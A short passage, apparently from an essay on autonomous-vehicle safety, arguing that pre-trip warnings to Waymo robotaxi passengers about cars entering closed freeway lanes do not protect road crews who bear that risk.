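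Once the car is moving, a robotaxi passenger can't do much with a warning either. If Waymo warned passengers before a trip that its cars sometimes drive into closed freeway lanes, the passengers could choose a route on surface streets. But those who accepted the risk would also be accepting it for the road crew, who would still depend on Waymo to repair the cars or keep them off the freeway.
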